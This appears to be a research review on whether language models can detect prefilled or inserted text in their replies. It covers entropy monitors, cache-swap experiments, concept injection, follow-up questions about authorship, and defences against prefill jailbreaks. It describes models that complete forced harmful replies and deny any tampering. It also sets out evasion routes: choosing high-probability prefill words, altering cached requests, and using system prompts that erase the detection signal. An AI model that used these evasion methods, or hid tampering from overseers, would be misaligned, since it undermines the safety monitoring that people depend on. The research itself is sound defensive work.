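To separate the effect of authorship from that of role, the researchers collected answers to the same 20 everyday questions, such as how vaccines work, from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other models. They gave Llama all the answers in three formats: as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and with no chat formatting. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in every format, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy regardless of which model wrote the answer.

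The researchers had all five models read one another's answers, and each model had its lowest entropy on its own, even when all five played a pirate or a scientist. If Llama's answers were simply more predictable than the others, every model should have had its lowest entropy on Llama's. Within Llama alone, entropy was lowest when the same persona wrote and read the text, and lowest of all when that persona was the default assistant. A customer who asks for a pirate may therefore raise the model's entropy slightly without forcing any words on it.

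The advantage for a model's own text grew steadily with model size, from essentially none at around 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. According to the summary, the three- to fourfold difference holds across size classes, but this comparison cannot be its source at every size. A detector that relied on the effect would get little signal from a small model.

Checkpoints of OLMo-3 32B, an open model released at several stages of training, show when the effect appears. The base model learns from general text. It is then trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training, or DPO), and on tasks whose results software can check (reinforcement learning). The table compares entropy on the model's own text with its average entropy on text from other models.

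| Training stage | Assistant's turn | User's turn | No chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower on own text | Higher on own text | Higher on own text |
| After preference training | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

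The effect's early appearance is surprising because neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training requires the model to continue its own text. G. and Lindsey suggest that training on the assistant's turns may make the model more confident in those turns, so it encounters fewer surprising tokens, which lowers its entropy further.

### How surprise changes entropy

That explanation assumes that unsurprising tokens make later predictions more confident. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B behaves this way. When the researchers lowered its sampling temperature, which made it choose likely tokens more often, its entropy fell as the text went on. At the standard temperature of 1, entropy stayed roughly flat.

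G. and Lindsey then tested single tokens. They fixed a context in which the model's prediction had entropy H, added one token, and measured the entropy H′ of the next prediction. They repeated this with tokens of 20 different ranks, from the most likely to much less likely ones. With ΔH = H′ − H, the results approximately followed

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β.

The fraction on the right measures how much more surprising the token was than the model's own choices would be on average, relative to H. The constant a is the model's sensitivity to this excess, and β is the change when the excess is zero. The sensitivity was similar for the post-trained model in a chat, the same model reading web text, and the base model reading web text. But β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in the chat.

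As an invented example, suppose H is 0.5, a is 0.2 and β is −0.3 in a chat. A token with a surprise of 0.5 is as surprising as expected, so entropy falls by 30%, to 0.35. A token with a surprise of 3.0 exceeds the expected level by five times H, so entropy rises by 70% (0.2 × 5 − 0.3 = 0.7), to 0.85. On web text, with β at zero, the same two tokens would give entropies of 0.5 and 1.0.

If the relation also holds for longer insertions, a prefill will raise entropy only when it contains words to which the model assigns low probability. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for high-probability words instead. The chat experiment added only one token, at the start of the reply, so it doesn't show how entropy responds to a whole inserted sentence.

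The researchers also tested whether the model's internal representation of surprise causes the change in entropy. They grouped activations by how surprising the incoming token was, averaged each group, and steered the model towards these averages in the first half of its layers. Steering towards high surprise raised entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. When they applied the same method to the representation of entropy itself, steering across a range of 0.93 nats changed the model's actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text.

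These averages also depended on who had written the text. The researchers replaced Llama's turns in conversations with turns from a small Qwen model, keeping the format the same. The directions representing entropy and surprise became nearly perpendicular to those for Llama's own turns. A classifier trained on this difference might detect text the model did not write better than entropy does, but G. and Lindsey did not test one.

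### When an inserted opening contradicts a plan

The haggis experiment concerns the choice of a whole reply's subject rather than of a single token. Entropy was higher when the inserted opening followed an open request to think of a food than when it followed a request to describe haggis. G. and Lindsey averaged entropy over tokens 6 to 300 in ten replies per condition. The rise appeared in all eight domains, but the pattern reversed in the base model. The researchers suggest that a model with no subject already fixed becomes more certain when an opening narrows its options. The reversal is evidence against the simpler explanation that naming the subject in the request makes any reply about it easier to predict, because that should also apply to the base model.

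Entropy may also have risen partly because of the form of the inserted openings. In a printed example, Llama starts its answer to an open request with "The concept I've chosen to explain is". The inserted openings go straight to the subject, which is natural after a request to describe haggis but abrupt after a request to think of a food. A better comparison would keep the open request and insert two openings in the same form, one about the food the model usually names and one about another food.

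The average over the whole reply also doesn't show how long the rise lasts. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a follow-up paper by the first author, suggests that it may fade. Llama answered a question in character, for example as a pirate captain, and then read the answer under an ordinary assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, its average surprise was two to three times as high as under the pirate prompt. By token 80, the difference had narrowed considerably. If entropy behaves the same way, a monitor would have to measure it soon after the inserted text, because the model adjusts to an unfamiliar style as it reads.

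### Altering the stored request

The model can also report on a prefill in words, and an experiment shows that this report depends on what the model has stored about the request. As a model processes text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each position at every attention head. Later positions use this store, called the cache, to retrieve information from earlier ones. Researchers can replace the cache entries for one request with those for another while leaving the visible conversation unchanged.

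G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply. The model had to answer the user's request and then judge whether they had. The researchers altered the cache in two ways:

- **To cause a false alarm**, they let the model choose its own subject after an open request, then replaced the cached request with one for a specific subject. In all eight domains, they found a point at which this made the model wrongly report a prefill.
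- **To hide a real prefill**, they inserted an opening about a specific subject after an open request, then replaced the cached request with one for that subject. They tried this in the five domains where short prefills reliably led to detection. Before the change, the model gave the correct verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards the probability was 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

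The change worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished its reply, just before it judged that reply. The words of the reply and the activations that had produced them were the same. The researchers conclude that the model stores its intended subject at the positions of the user's request and compares it with the reply only when judging the reply.

The false alarms are weaker evidence for a stored intention than the real prefills. A request to describe haggis names haggis, so after the replacement, a reply about pizza no longer answers the cached request. The model may have detected that mismatch without using any plan. With the real prefills, the request to think of a food allowed haggis, and the model still reported the prefill, though it might have detected it from the abrupt opening. Swapping the caches of two open requests for which the model had planned different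 subjects would test the idea more directly.

The model's explanation does not reliably show how it reached its verdict. In one printed transcript, Llama wrote that its first sentence seemed more poetic than its usual tone, but the prompt had instructed it to look for changes of style. The cache experiment shows that the verdict can reverse even when every word of the reply stays the same.

### Whether the verdict uses entropy

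G. and Lindsey offer two pieces of evidence that the model does not reach its verdict by detecting its own uncertainty. If it did, self-report would add little to an entropy monitor. First, the late cache change reversed the verdict without changing any entropy during the answer. Second, they split the effect of the cache change on the attention layers' output into a part along the directions for entropy and surprise and a part perpendicular to them. Adding only the perpendicular part had the full effect on the verdict, while adding only the entropy and surprise part left it unchanged.

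Entropy directions can still influence other judgements of authorship. G. asked the same Llama model whether it or someone else had written a one-sentence summary. Without steering, the model claimed authorship with an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. Steering along an entropy direction raised both figures to about 0.99 or lowered both to about 0.05. Most of the effect came from steering the text before the summary. Steering only the summary never made the model claim human text as its own.

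These results concern different tasks. The summary appeared in the user's message, so the model had no plan for that reply to compare it with. G. had also fitted the entropy direction to the prediction one position ahead. The two mechanisms therefore seem separate for verdicts on prefills, but not for self-recognition in general.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the model will claim the text as its own, either. Llama's entropy is very low on Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence because it has memorised them, yet it almost never claimed to have written them. An entropy detector could therefore miss a prefill that forced the model to recite a famous passage. No single probe direction that G. measured correlated above about 0.6 with the model's claims of authorship, so the model probably combines several signals.

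When asked for an explicit report, models are not necessarily better at judging their own text than other models' text. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models detected edits with only very modest accuracy, and did about as well on other models' chains of thought as on their own.

### Entropy under the three tests

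The haggis experiment shows that entropy passes the harmless-coercion test, at least for short, simple requests to one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Nobody has yet run the content test on this signal. G. and Lindsey propose that a model's sensitivity to foreign text could help defend against prefill jailbreaks, but they tried no harmful prefills. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) did try them in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, but they questioned the models afterwards rather than measuring entropy. A fair test would compare forced harmful text with harmful text that the model produced without being forced, rather than with refusals. Refusals tend to use predictable stock phrases, so a harmful answer would probably have higher entropy than a refusal even if nobody had forced it.

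In the steering experiment, changing the representation of surprise changed entropy, so that part of the mechanism is causal. The experiment did not test whether higher entropy makes a model more likely to abandon the inserted text. A model could become less certain of its wording and still continue with the subject it was given.

The study also reports no false positive rate, and the average differences it found do not imply a low one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that entropy averages 0.3 nats in a model's ordinary replies and 0.5 in prefilled ones, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. The AUROC would be about 0.83, but a threshold of about 0.55 nats, which flags 5% of ordinary replies, would catch only 38% of prefilled ones.

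Ordinary tool use is likely to cause false alarms. When a model searches the web or runs a program, the result enters its context as text that it did not write. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) measured entropy in such models and found a sharp rise over the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. Search results raised it more than the output of Python programs did. *ProCredit* (2026) found that entropy was higher after a tool reported an error than after an ordinary turn. In its 9-billion-parameter model, the rise was concentrated early in the 120 tokens that followed. The models in both studies had received new information but had not been coerced.

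G. and Lindsey acknowledge that they did not study conversations in which the model's own text alternates with tool results, documents and files. Anyone building a monitor for such conversations would at least need to know where each piece of outside text begins and ends, and how much entropy normally rises after it.

### Defences based on entropy or on the model's earlier state

Other researchers have built defences from entropy, but mostly to detect suspicious prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for adversarial text that an attacker has added to the end of a request. Their detector measures the model's entropy at each token of the user's message. It subtracts the median entropy on the system prompt and divides by a measure of spread to obtain a score Z, then keeps a running total:

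W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + Z(t) − k).

The constant k is zero in the main experiments. If Z is 0.4, −1.1, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.9 at five successive tokens, the total goes from 0.4 to 0, since it cannot fall below zero, and then to 1.0, 2.3 and 3.2. Later negative values cancel a brief spike, while a lasting rise accumulates until the total crosses a threshold. The same calculation could in principle locate foreign text inside a reply.

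The detector had an AUROC of 0.88 on LLaMA-2-7B. At the threshold that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms, about 20% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. The reported figures together imply that it flagged roughly 22% of all harmless prompts. The researchers made the test difficult by choosing harmless prompts that were about as unpredictable overall as the attacks.

The running total worked better with surprise, reaching an AUROC of 0.918, than with entropy. This matters for prefills because whoever runs the model can compute the surprise of inserted words directly, whereas entropy after those words measures the same mismatch less directly. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks in other positions and text returned by tools to future work. They also warn that attackers might adapt by keeping changes in entropy small.

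An entropy signal can also reflect a prompt's style. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, converted activations from intermediate layers into next-token predictions and measured how their entropy changed across a prompt. The trend separated harmful requests from ordinary ones with an average AUROC of 0.94 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style, the AUROC fell to about 0.35 in both models, so the detector usually ranked the harmless prompt as more suspicious. Entropy fell across harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma.

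*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak defence based on a different kind of entropy, which measures how widely a layer's attention spreads over earlier tokens. The defence compares this entropy during the reply with its level at the end of the prompt. If attention stays more diffuse than it was at the end of the prompt, the defence shrinks or reverses what that layer adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of jailbreak attempts that failed rose from 38.1% to 97.0%, and the model refused only 1.4% of harmless but sensitive requests.

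Without the comparison with each prompt's own baseline, the defence still stopped 93.7% of attacks, but the model refused 77.8% of the harmless requests. An entropy monitor for prefills would probably need a similar baseline, since some requests call for far less predictable answers than others. These results do not show that attention entropy detects coercion. The attacks were jailbreak prompts rather than inserted replies, and Dang and colleagues describe the signal as a way to control the intervention, not as a label of harmfulness. They have not yet tested attackers who adapt to it.

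*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026), the defence closest to the idea of a stored intention, uses a model's harm and refusal signals instead of entropy. It reads both signals just before a prefill begins and follows them through the inserted words with the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words an intermediate activation makes the model likely to write. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level for harmless requests, while the harm signal was still above that level. In attacks that failed, the refusal signal recovered more strongly during the reply.

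*J-Anchor* uses the earlier reading as a target for the rest of the reply. For each direction associated with refusal, the target is

target = ρ × max(refusal before the prefill, harm before the prefill),

where ρ sets the strength and both readings are in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. If refusal was 4, harm was 5 and ρ is 1, the target is 5. If refusal then falls to 0.5 during the prefill, the defence adds back the missing 4.5. Yang and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the success of both short and long prefills in four open models, while largely preserving their answers to harmless requests.

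This defence compares the model's state before and after the inserted text, which a conflict score read only from the prompt cannot do. It also avoids some of the false alarms that tool results might cause in an entropy monitor, since a rise in uncertainty alone does not activate it. But it loses the main advantage of entropy, because it activates only if the model judges the request risky. It would therefore do nothing about an inserted opening on a harmless subject such as haggis.

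## Asking a model whether it meant what it said

Entropy and refusal readings require access to a model's probabilities or activations, which providers seldom share. But anyone who can send the model another message can ask it about its last reply, including whether it meant what it wrote. The answer is most useful if it draws on something besides the visible text. If the model only rereads its reply and classifies it as odd or harmful, a separate classifier could get the same information from the transcript.

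### A forced word and an injected concept

Lindsey tries to separate these possibilities with a prefill experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic published in 2025. He gave Claude models a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, and asked what word came to mind. He then replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually said it was an accident.

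A model could conclude that it didn't mean to say "bread" by rereading the sentence, working out what it would have said, and finding that "bread" is an unlikely answer. It could also check the activations it stored when it first read the sentence, which may already encode what it was about to say. When the word is random, both methods lead to the same conclusion. To tell them apart, Lindsey changed the stored activations but not the text, using a form of activation steering he calls concept injection.

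To find a vector for "bread", he asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded its activations just before the reply. He then subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v = h(bread) − mean(h over 100 other words).

At that position the model is about to mention bread, so v should resemble a plan to do so. Lindsey added v to the activations on the sentence's tokens, one layer at a time and at five strengths from 1 to 16. The model then often said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. In one case it went on to call that reason bizarre and took it back.

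Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and a judge model counted how often Claude disowned the word. He also ran three checks:

- **A random concept.** He injected the vector for some other word, in case any disturbance would make the model more agreeable. The matching concept reduced disavowals by more.
- **A later injection.** He injected the matching concept on the tokens of the follow-up question, after the forced word. This had no similar effect, so it isn't enough for the concept to be active while the model answers.
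- **Copying the sentence.** He asked the model to repeat the sentence during the injection, to make sure that it could still read it.

The effect appeared only within a range of layers and was strongest slightly past the middle of Claude Opus 4.1. It was absent at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, although that layer was the best one for a different task, noticing and naming an injected concept. So the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

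Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many older Claude models showed a smaller one. The comparison uses each model's best result across all layers and injection strengths. With 50 trials per setting, the best of many noisy results tends to be too high, so some of the small effects may be due to chance. Lindsey partly offset this by measuring each reduction from the lower of two rates, the one with no injection and the one with a random concept injected.

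The experiment shows that the verdict depends on stored activations as well as on the words in the conversation, but it is less clear that those activations contain an intention. Lindsey injected the concept while the model was reading the sentence, so the model may have stored the sentence as being partly about bread. If it later checked which word fit that sentence, "bread" would seem reasonable even if the model had never planned to say it. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between rereading the raw input and consulting a finished plan. Replacing the stored request, as G. and Lindsey did in Llama-3.1-70B, also reverses a model's verdict but leaves some of the same ambiguity.

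Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and not to be simply inferred from text the model has already written. After an injection, the model's answer depends on its internal state but is false, because someone else chose the word. The experiment also had no condition in which the model chose its own word, so it can't show how often Claude would disown a word it had chosen, which anyone building a detector would need to know.

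### The same question after a harmful reply

Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to design a system for intercepting and delaying political emails, and wrote the start of a compliant reply for it. The model completed the design. They then asked, in Lindsey's wording, whether it had meant to say that, and it answered that it had.

They put the same question to ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 1,085 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. Each model answered every prompt once without interference (the control) and once after a prefill, which the researchers tailored to the prompt and the model where they could. A classifier then sorted the answers to the follow-up question into those that claimed the reply as intended and those that disowned it. The main measure is the recognition gap:

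gap = P(claim | control) − P(claim | prefill).

The main results cover only prompts where the prefill changed how a safety classifier labelled the reply. Typically the model gave a safe reply, such as a refusal, without the prefill and a harmful one with it. Qwen3-14B had 456 such prompts. It claimed 86.8% of its own replies and 12.7% of the prefilled ones, a gap of 74.1 points, which was the largest of any model.

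| Model | Own replies claimed | Prefilled replies claimed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.5% | 6.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 13.0% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 41.2% | 27.3% | 14.0 |
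| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |

On average, the models claimed to have intended 25.3% of prefilled replies. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-32B account for half of that figure, and the other eight average about 16%. But a low rate doesn't show that a model recognises prefilled text. Qwen3-4B had the lowest rate because it disowned nearly every reply, including 86% of those it had written without interference.

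If a detector flags any reply the model disowns, the gap is its detection rate, 1 − P(claim | prefill), minus its false positive rate, 1 − P(claim | control). With Qwen3-14B, the detector would catch 87.3% of prefilled replies and wrongly flag 13.2% of the others. With Llama-3.1-8B, it would catch 91.1% but wrongly flag 56.8%.

Even the better of these would be hard to use where attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 replies follow a prefill. At Qwen3-14B's rates, the detector would flag 87 of them along with about 13,200 ordinary replies, so about one flag in 150 would be correct. The true figure could be better or worse, because the study measured false positives only on replies to harmful requests.

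Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps, but larger models did not always have large gaps. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a smaller gap than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, and among the Qwen models the gap peaked at 14 billion parameters. The gap rose steadily with size only in the Gemma family.

The classifier's labels add some uncertainty. It agreed reasonably well with human annotators on 200 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but some answers fit neither of its two categories well because they don't really address the question. In the researchers' examples, the classifier counts Qwen3-4B's answer that it does not create explicit content as claiming the reply, and Llama-3.1-8B's answer that it cannot give guidance on illegal activities as disowning it.

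### Refusals compared with harmful answers

The recognition gap mostly compares safe replies with harmful ones. A model that always stood by its refusals and apologised for harmful text would have a large gap, even if it had no information about who wrote the text. Nguyen and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment that help test this explanation. In one they inserted harmless text, and in the other they removed the refusal direction from the model's weights. The table gives the gap in points across all prompts, so the ordinary gaps are smaller than those above.

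| Model | Harmful prefill | Harmful prefill, refusal direction removed | Harmful prefill, random direction removed (average of ten) | Harmless prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 | 34.2 |

For the harmless prefill, the researchers took the model's own reply to an unrelated general-knowledge question, such as one on photosynthesis, and cut it to the length of the harmful prefill. They kept the harmful request the same. Both Qwen models claimed these replies about as often as replies they wrote without a prefill, so their answers fail the harmless-coercion test. The models seem to disown a reply because its content is harmful.

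The Gemma models disowned the harmless prefills even more often than the harmful ones, which rules out harm as the only cause. But a passage about photosynthesis is clearly irrelevant to a request for a phishing email, and a model could detect that by rereading the conversation. Lindsey's random words were equally out of place, which is why he needed the injection. Nguyen and colleagues didn't use one, so Gemma may have disowned the harmless prefills just because they were irrelevant. Llama-3.1-8B fell between the two families.

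The researchers then removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On the prompts where the prefill had changed the safety label, every gap fell to within 6 points of zero. This may be because the models disown harmful replies through the same mechanism that makes them refuse, but the gap could also have shrunk because the control replies changed. The researchers reran the evaluation on the edited models, which are much less inclined to refuse, so many of the control replies were probably harmful too. That would shrink the gap by making the two kinds of reply more alike. A cleaner test would keep the original transcripts and remove the direction only while the model answers the follow-up question.

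The change in the separate claim rates is better evidence. Llama-3.1-8B claimed 28.6% of prefilled replies before the edit and 60.6% after it, and the rate in the two smaller Qwen models shown above also rose by about 32 points. The prefilled replies were no less harmful than before, so the edit must have made these models more likely to endorse harmful text. Gemma-3-12B's gap instead fell to zero because the model became more likely to disown everything, claiming only about 18% of replies in either condition. In both larger Gemma models, removing the direction also disturbed harmless behaviour more than the researchers' own limits allowed.

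Removing random directions closed part of the gap in several models and all of it in Qwen3-14B. This is surprising because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually carries a tiny share of any activation. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed after removing either random directions or the refusal direction, so the models were not broadly damaged. The answers to the follow-up question may be sensitive to even small changes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is sufficient to account for the gap but is not the only thing that mediates it. Gemma-3-27B was the only model where removing random directions left the gap intact and removing the refusal direction nearly closed it.

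### Explanations that leave out the tampering

A model can disown a reply without reporting that someone else wrote part of it. Nguyen and colleagues also asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Qwen3-14B, which had disowned 87% of the prefilled replies in the main comparison, denied tampering about 99.9% of the time, with or without a prefill. Qwen3-8B always denied it. Llama-3.1-8B did somewhat better, denying tampering in 97.5% of control cases and 83.4% of prefilled ones, as did Gemma-3-12B, at 88.3% and 70.9%. On one of the four benchmarks, Gemma-3-27B was more likely to deny tampering when the reply had been prefilled than when it had not.

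The reasons models gave for disowning a reply follow the same pattern. The researchers sorted 6,767 of them into eight categories. Llama mostly cited its policies, Qwen mostly said it had not intended the output, and Gemma mostly blamed a failure of its safety protocols. No category covers interference by another person, and only 0.4% of the answers fell outside all eight. The question may have discouraged that explanation, since it asked only whether the model meant the reply or produced it by accident.

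Models seldom report tampering unprompted, either. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) had 19 open models answer simple factual questions and replaced every "the" in their replies with an unrelated word or phrase as they wrote. In all 19, average surprise over the eight tokens after a replacement was 0.06 to 0.54 nats higher than in an undisturbed answer. Yet the models reported a substitution in fewer than 0.1% of replies. When they did remark on the odd word, they attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

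The size of a model's rise in surprise did not predict whether it would comment. The model gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but flagged an odd word in only 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of 0.18 nats and flagged one in 46%. An entropy monitor and a model's own remarks can therefore disagree. The rise is hard to interpret, though, because the repeated substitutions made most replies incoherent, and incoherent text is hard to predict whoever wrote it. Cetoli also asked no follow-up question, and some models might have recognised the substitution if asked.

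The answer to a follow-up question is also easy to change. Nguyen and colleagues added a system prompt that gave the models an insecure, eager-to-please personality and did not mention authorship. Qwen3-14B's gap over all prompts fell from 41.8 points to −2.9, and the gaps of the four other models they tested fell to 2.7 points or less. With that system prompt, Llama-3.1-8B claimed only about 8% of its replies, whether or not they had been prefilled. An attacker who can write the system prompt may therefore be able to remove the signal without changing the model's weights. An operator could also remove it accidentally by giving a chatbot a timid personality.

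### Training models to disown forced replies

If models report poorly on their own replies, a developer might train them to do it better. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on nine of the ten models, using imitation of correct answers, preference training and reinforcement learning. Each method trained the models to claim replies written without interference and disown those that followed a prefill. They trained on prompts from three benchmarks and tested on 584 prompts from the fourth.

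The gap widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B it grew from 20.7 points to between 63.0 and 67.0. Most of the gain came from the model claiming more of its own replies, 71% to 80%, up from 39.9%. It also claimed fewer of the prefilled replies, 4.1% to 16.4%, down from 19.2%. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering, where Llama's gap shrank from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3. This suggests that the training taught the models how to answer a particular question.

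The training also made most models easier to attack. The success rate of prefill attacks rose from 39.6% to between 66.4% and 68.2% on Gemma-3-27B, and from 47.6% to about 61% on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B it appeared to fall by up to 6.3 points, but it rose slightly when the researchers used a larger safety classifier to judge the replies. By that classifier, the rate rose for every combination of model and training method except one, where it fell by 0.9 points.

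Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model uses the same weights to continue a prefill and to answer questions about it later. Training that changes the answers can therefore change the continuation, although nothing in the training rewarded harmful text. In the recovery training that Qi and colleagues used, the model learned to break off a harmful answer and refuse. Nguyen and colleagues instead trained the model only to answer a follow-up question, asked after any harmful answer was already complete. It may be possible to combine the two kinds of training, but they did not try.

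The researchers recommend screening a model's outputs with an independent safeguard instead of relying on the model's self-reports. This seems right for harmful text, because a separate classifier can read the same reply, is not part of the conversation, and doesn't require training that weakens the model's resistance.

### A stored intention or a fresh judgement

When a harmful reply is prefilled, the model has two possible reasons to disown it. The reply contradicts the model's intention to refuse, and it is also objectionable in itself. Finding out which reason matters requires cases where only one applies, such as harmless text that the model would not have chosen or harmful text that it wrote freely.

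The harmless cases support different explanations for different models. A fresh judgement that the text is objectionable explains the Qwen results well, because those models disowned harmful prefills and accepted harmless ones, even though they would have written neither. Rereading the text cannot fully explain the results for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, because Lindsey changed the models' verdict without changing the text. Both explanations remain possible for Gemma.

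The difference may come from the models or the task. Lindsey asked for a single word about a neutral sentence, so there was nothing harmful to judge, and a stored prediction may have been the best evidence available. After a long harmful reply, a model can judge from the text alone and may not need its earlier state. The Claude models are also larger commercial systems than the ones Nguyen and colleagues could edit, and Wang and colleagues found that frontier models vary considerably in how readily they disown inserted text.

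Other work on concept injection suggests that refusal is not a general basis for self-report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected concepts into Gemma-3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the injection strength used for this comparison, it reported 10.8% of the injections, with no false alarms. After the researchers removed the refusal direction, it reported 63.8%, and the false alarm rate rose to 7.3%. They suggest that training models to refuse also teaches them to deny having thoughts. In the same model, however, removing a refusal direction nearly eliminated the recognition gap for harmful prefills. If both kinds of report relied on one ability, removing refusal should have affected both in the same way. It is more likely that disowning a harmful reply depends on the model's readiness to refuse, while noticing an injection depends on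 something that refusal training suppresses.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduced the detection of injected thoughts in two large open models and found evidence that a model can notice an injection without knowing what concept it contains. A model with only this ability might correctly report that something was wrong with its reply but be unable to say what it would have written otherwise.

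An experiment combining the two studies could settle more of the question. Researchers could insert a harmful reply, then alter the activations stored for the request to resemble those of a model about to comply, without changing the text. If the model then accepted the reply as its own, its verdict would depend on a stored intention even for harmful text. If it still disowned the reply, its verdict would depend on the text, and the follow-up question would be working as a harm classifier.

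## How often frontier models notice or resist an inserted reply

In a study with the UK government's AI Security Institute, Wang and colleagues inserted opinions about trivial choices, such as between a ceramic mug and a glass tumbler, to rule out harm as a reason for disowning a reply. They left out political and ethical questions because a model might disown a political opinion just by reasoning that an assistant like it wouldn't express one.

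The researchers wanted to know how far they could trust safety tests. Evaluators often write misbehaviour into a model's earlier turns and check whether the model continues it. If the model recognises the insertion, it may behave well for that reason alone, and the test will overstate its safety.

### Questions, insertions and measures

GPT-5 wrote 3,000 either-or questions, which the researchers cut to 1,527 by removing near-duplicates. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in all seven rephrasings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 346 for DeepSeek V3. Since each of the eight models had its own set of questions, their scores are not strictly comparable.

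The researchers inserted text in three places. In the first condition, the reply began with a few sentences of reasoning that leaned towards one option and broke off mid-sentence. The researchers could not insert text into the hidden reasoning of closed models such as Claude, so they put this passage in the visible reply, behind a thinking tag. In the second condition, they wrote the opening of the answer itself, as in the example of blockbuster games. In the third, they supplied a complete answer as the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for one final choice.

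The inserted text argued for either the model's usual choice or the other option. In the main tests, the model under study had been instructed to write this text itself in a separate session, so a difference in style between two models can't explain the main results.

The researchers measured detection and resistance separately. For detection, they asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text came from someone else, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. For resistance, GPT-5 judged whether the reply's final position departed from the inserted one, and counted hedging as a departure.

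The study scores detection by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ [P("not me" | inserted text) + P("me" | own text)].

The score averages the share of insertions a model detects and the share of its own text it recognizes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, the same as chance. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% when the inserted reasoning opposed its preference. It never disowned its own text, so it must have detected only about 35% of the insertions.

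### Noticing and resisting come apart

Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases, more often than it reported an insertion. The table shows how the two measures overlapped when the inserted text opposed the model's preference. The last column is derived from the others.

| Inserted text | Answered "not me" | Answered "not me" but kept the inserted view | Left the inserted view but answered "me" | Neither noticed nor resisted |
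|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% | 40% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

Detection and resistance disagreed in 32% to 40% of trials, depending on where the text was inserted. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer, Opus usually finished the argument, even if it later said the words were not its own. A new question from the user made it easier for Opus to return to its usual choice, but it then seldom reported anything wrong with the earlier turn. Across all models and conditions, balanced accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08).

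Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher detection rate than Opus. It answered "not me" for 89% of inserted reasoning, 66% of inserted openings, and at most 4% of its own text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never answered "not me", although they sometimes returned to their usual choice.

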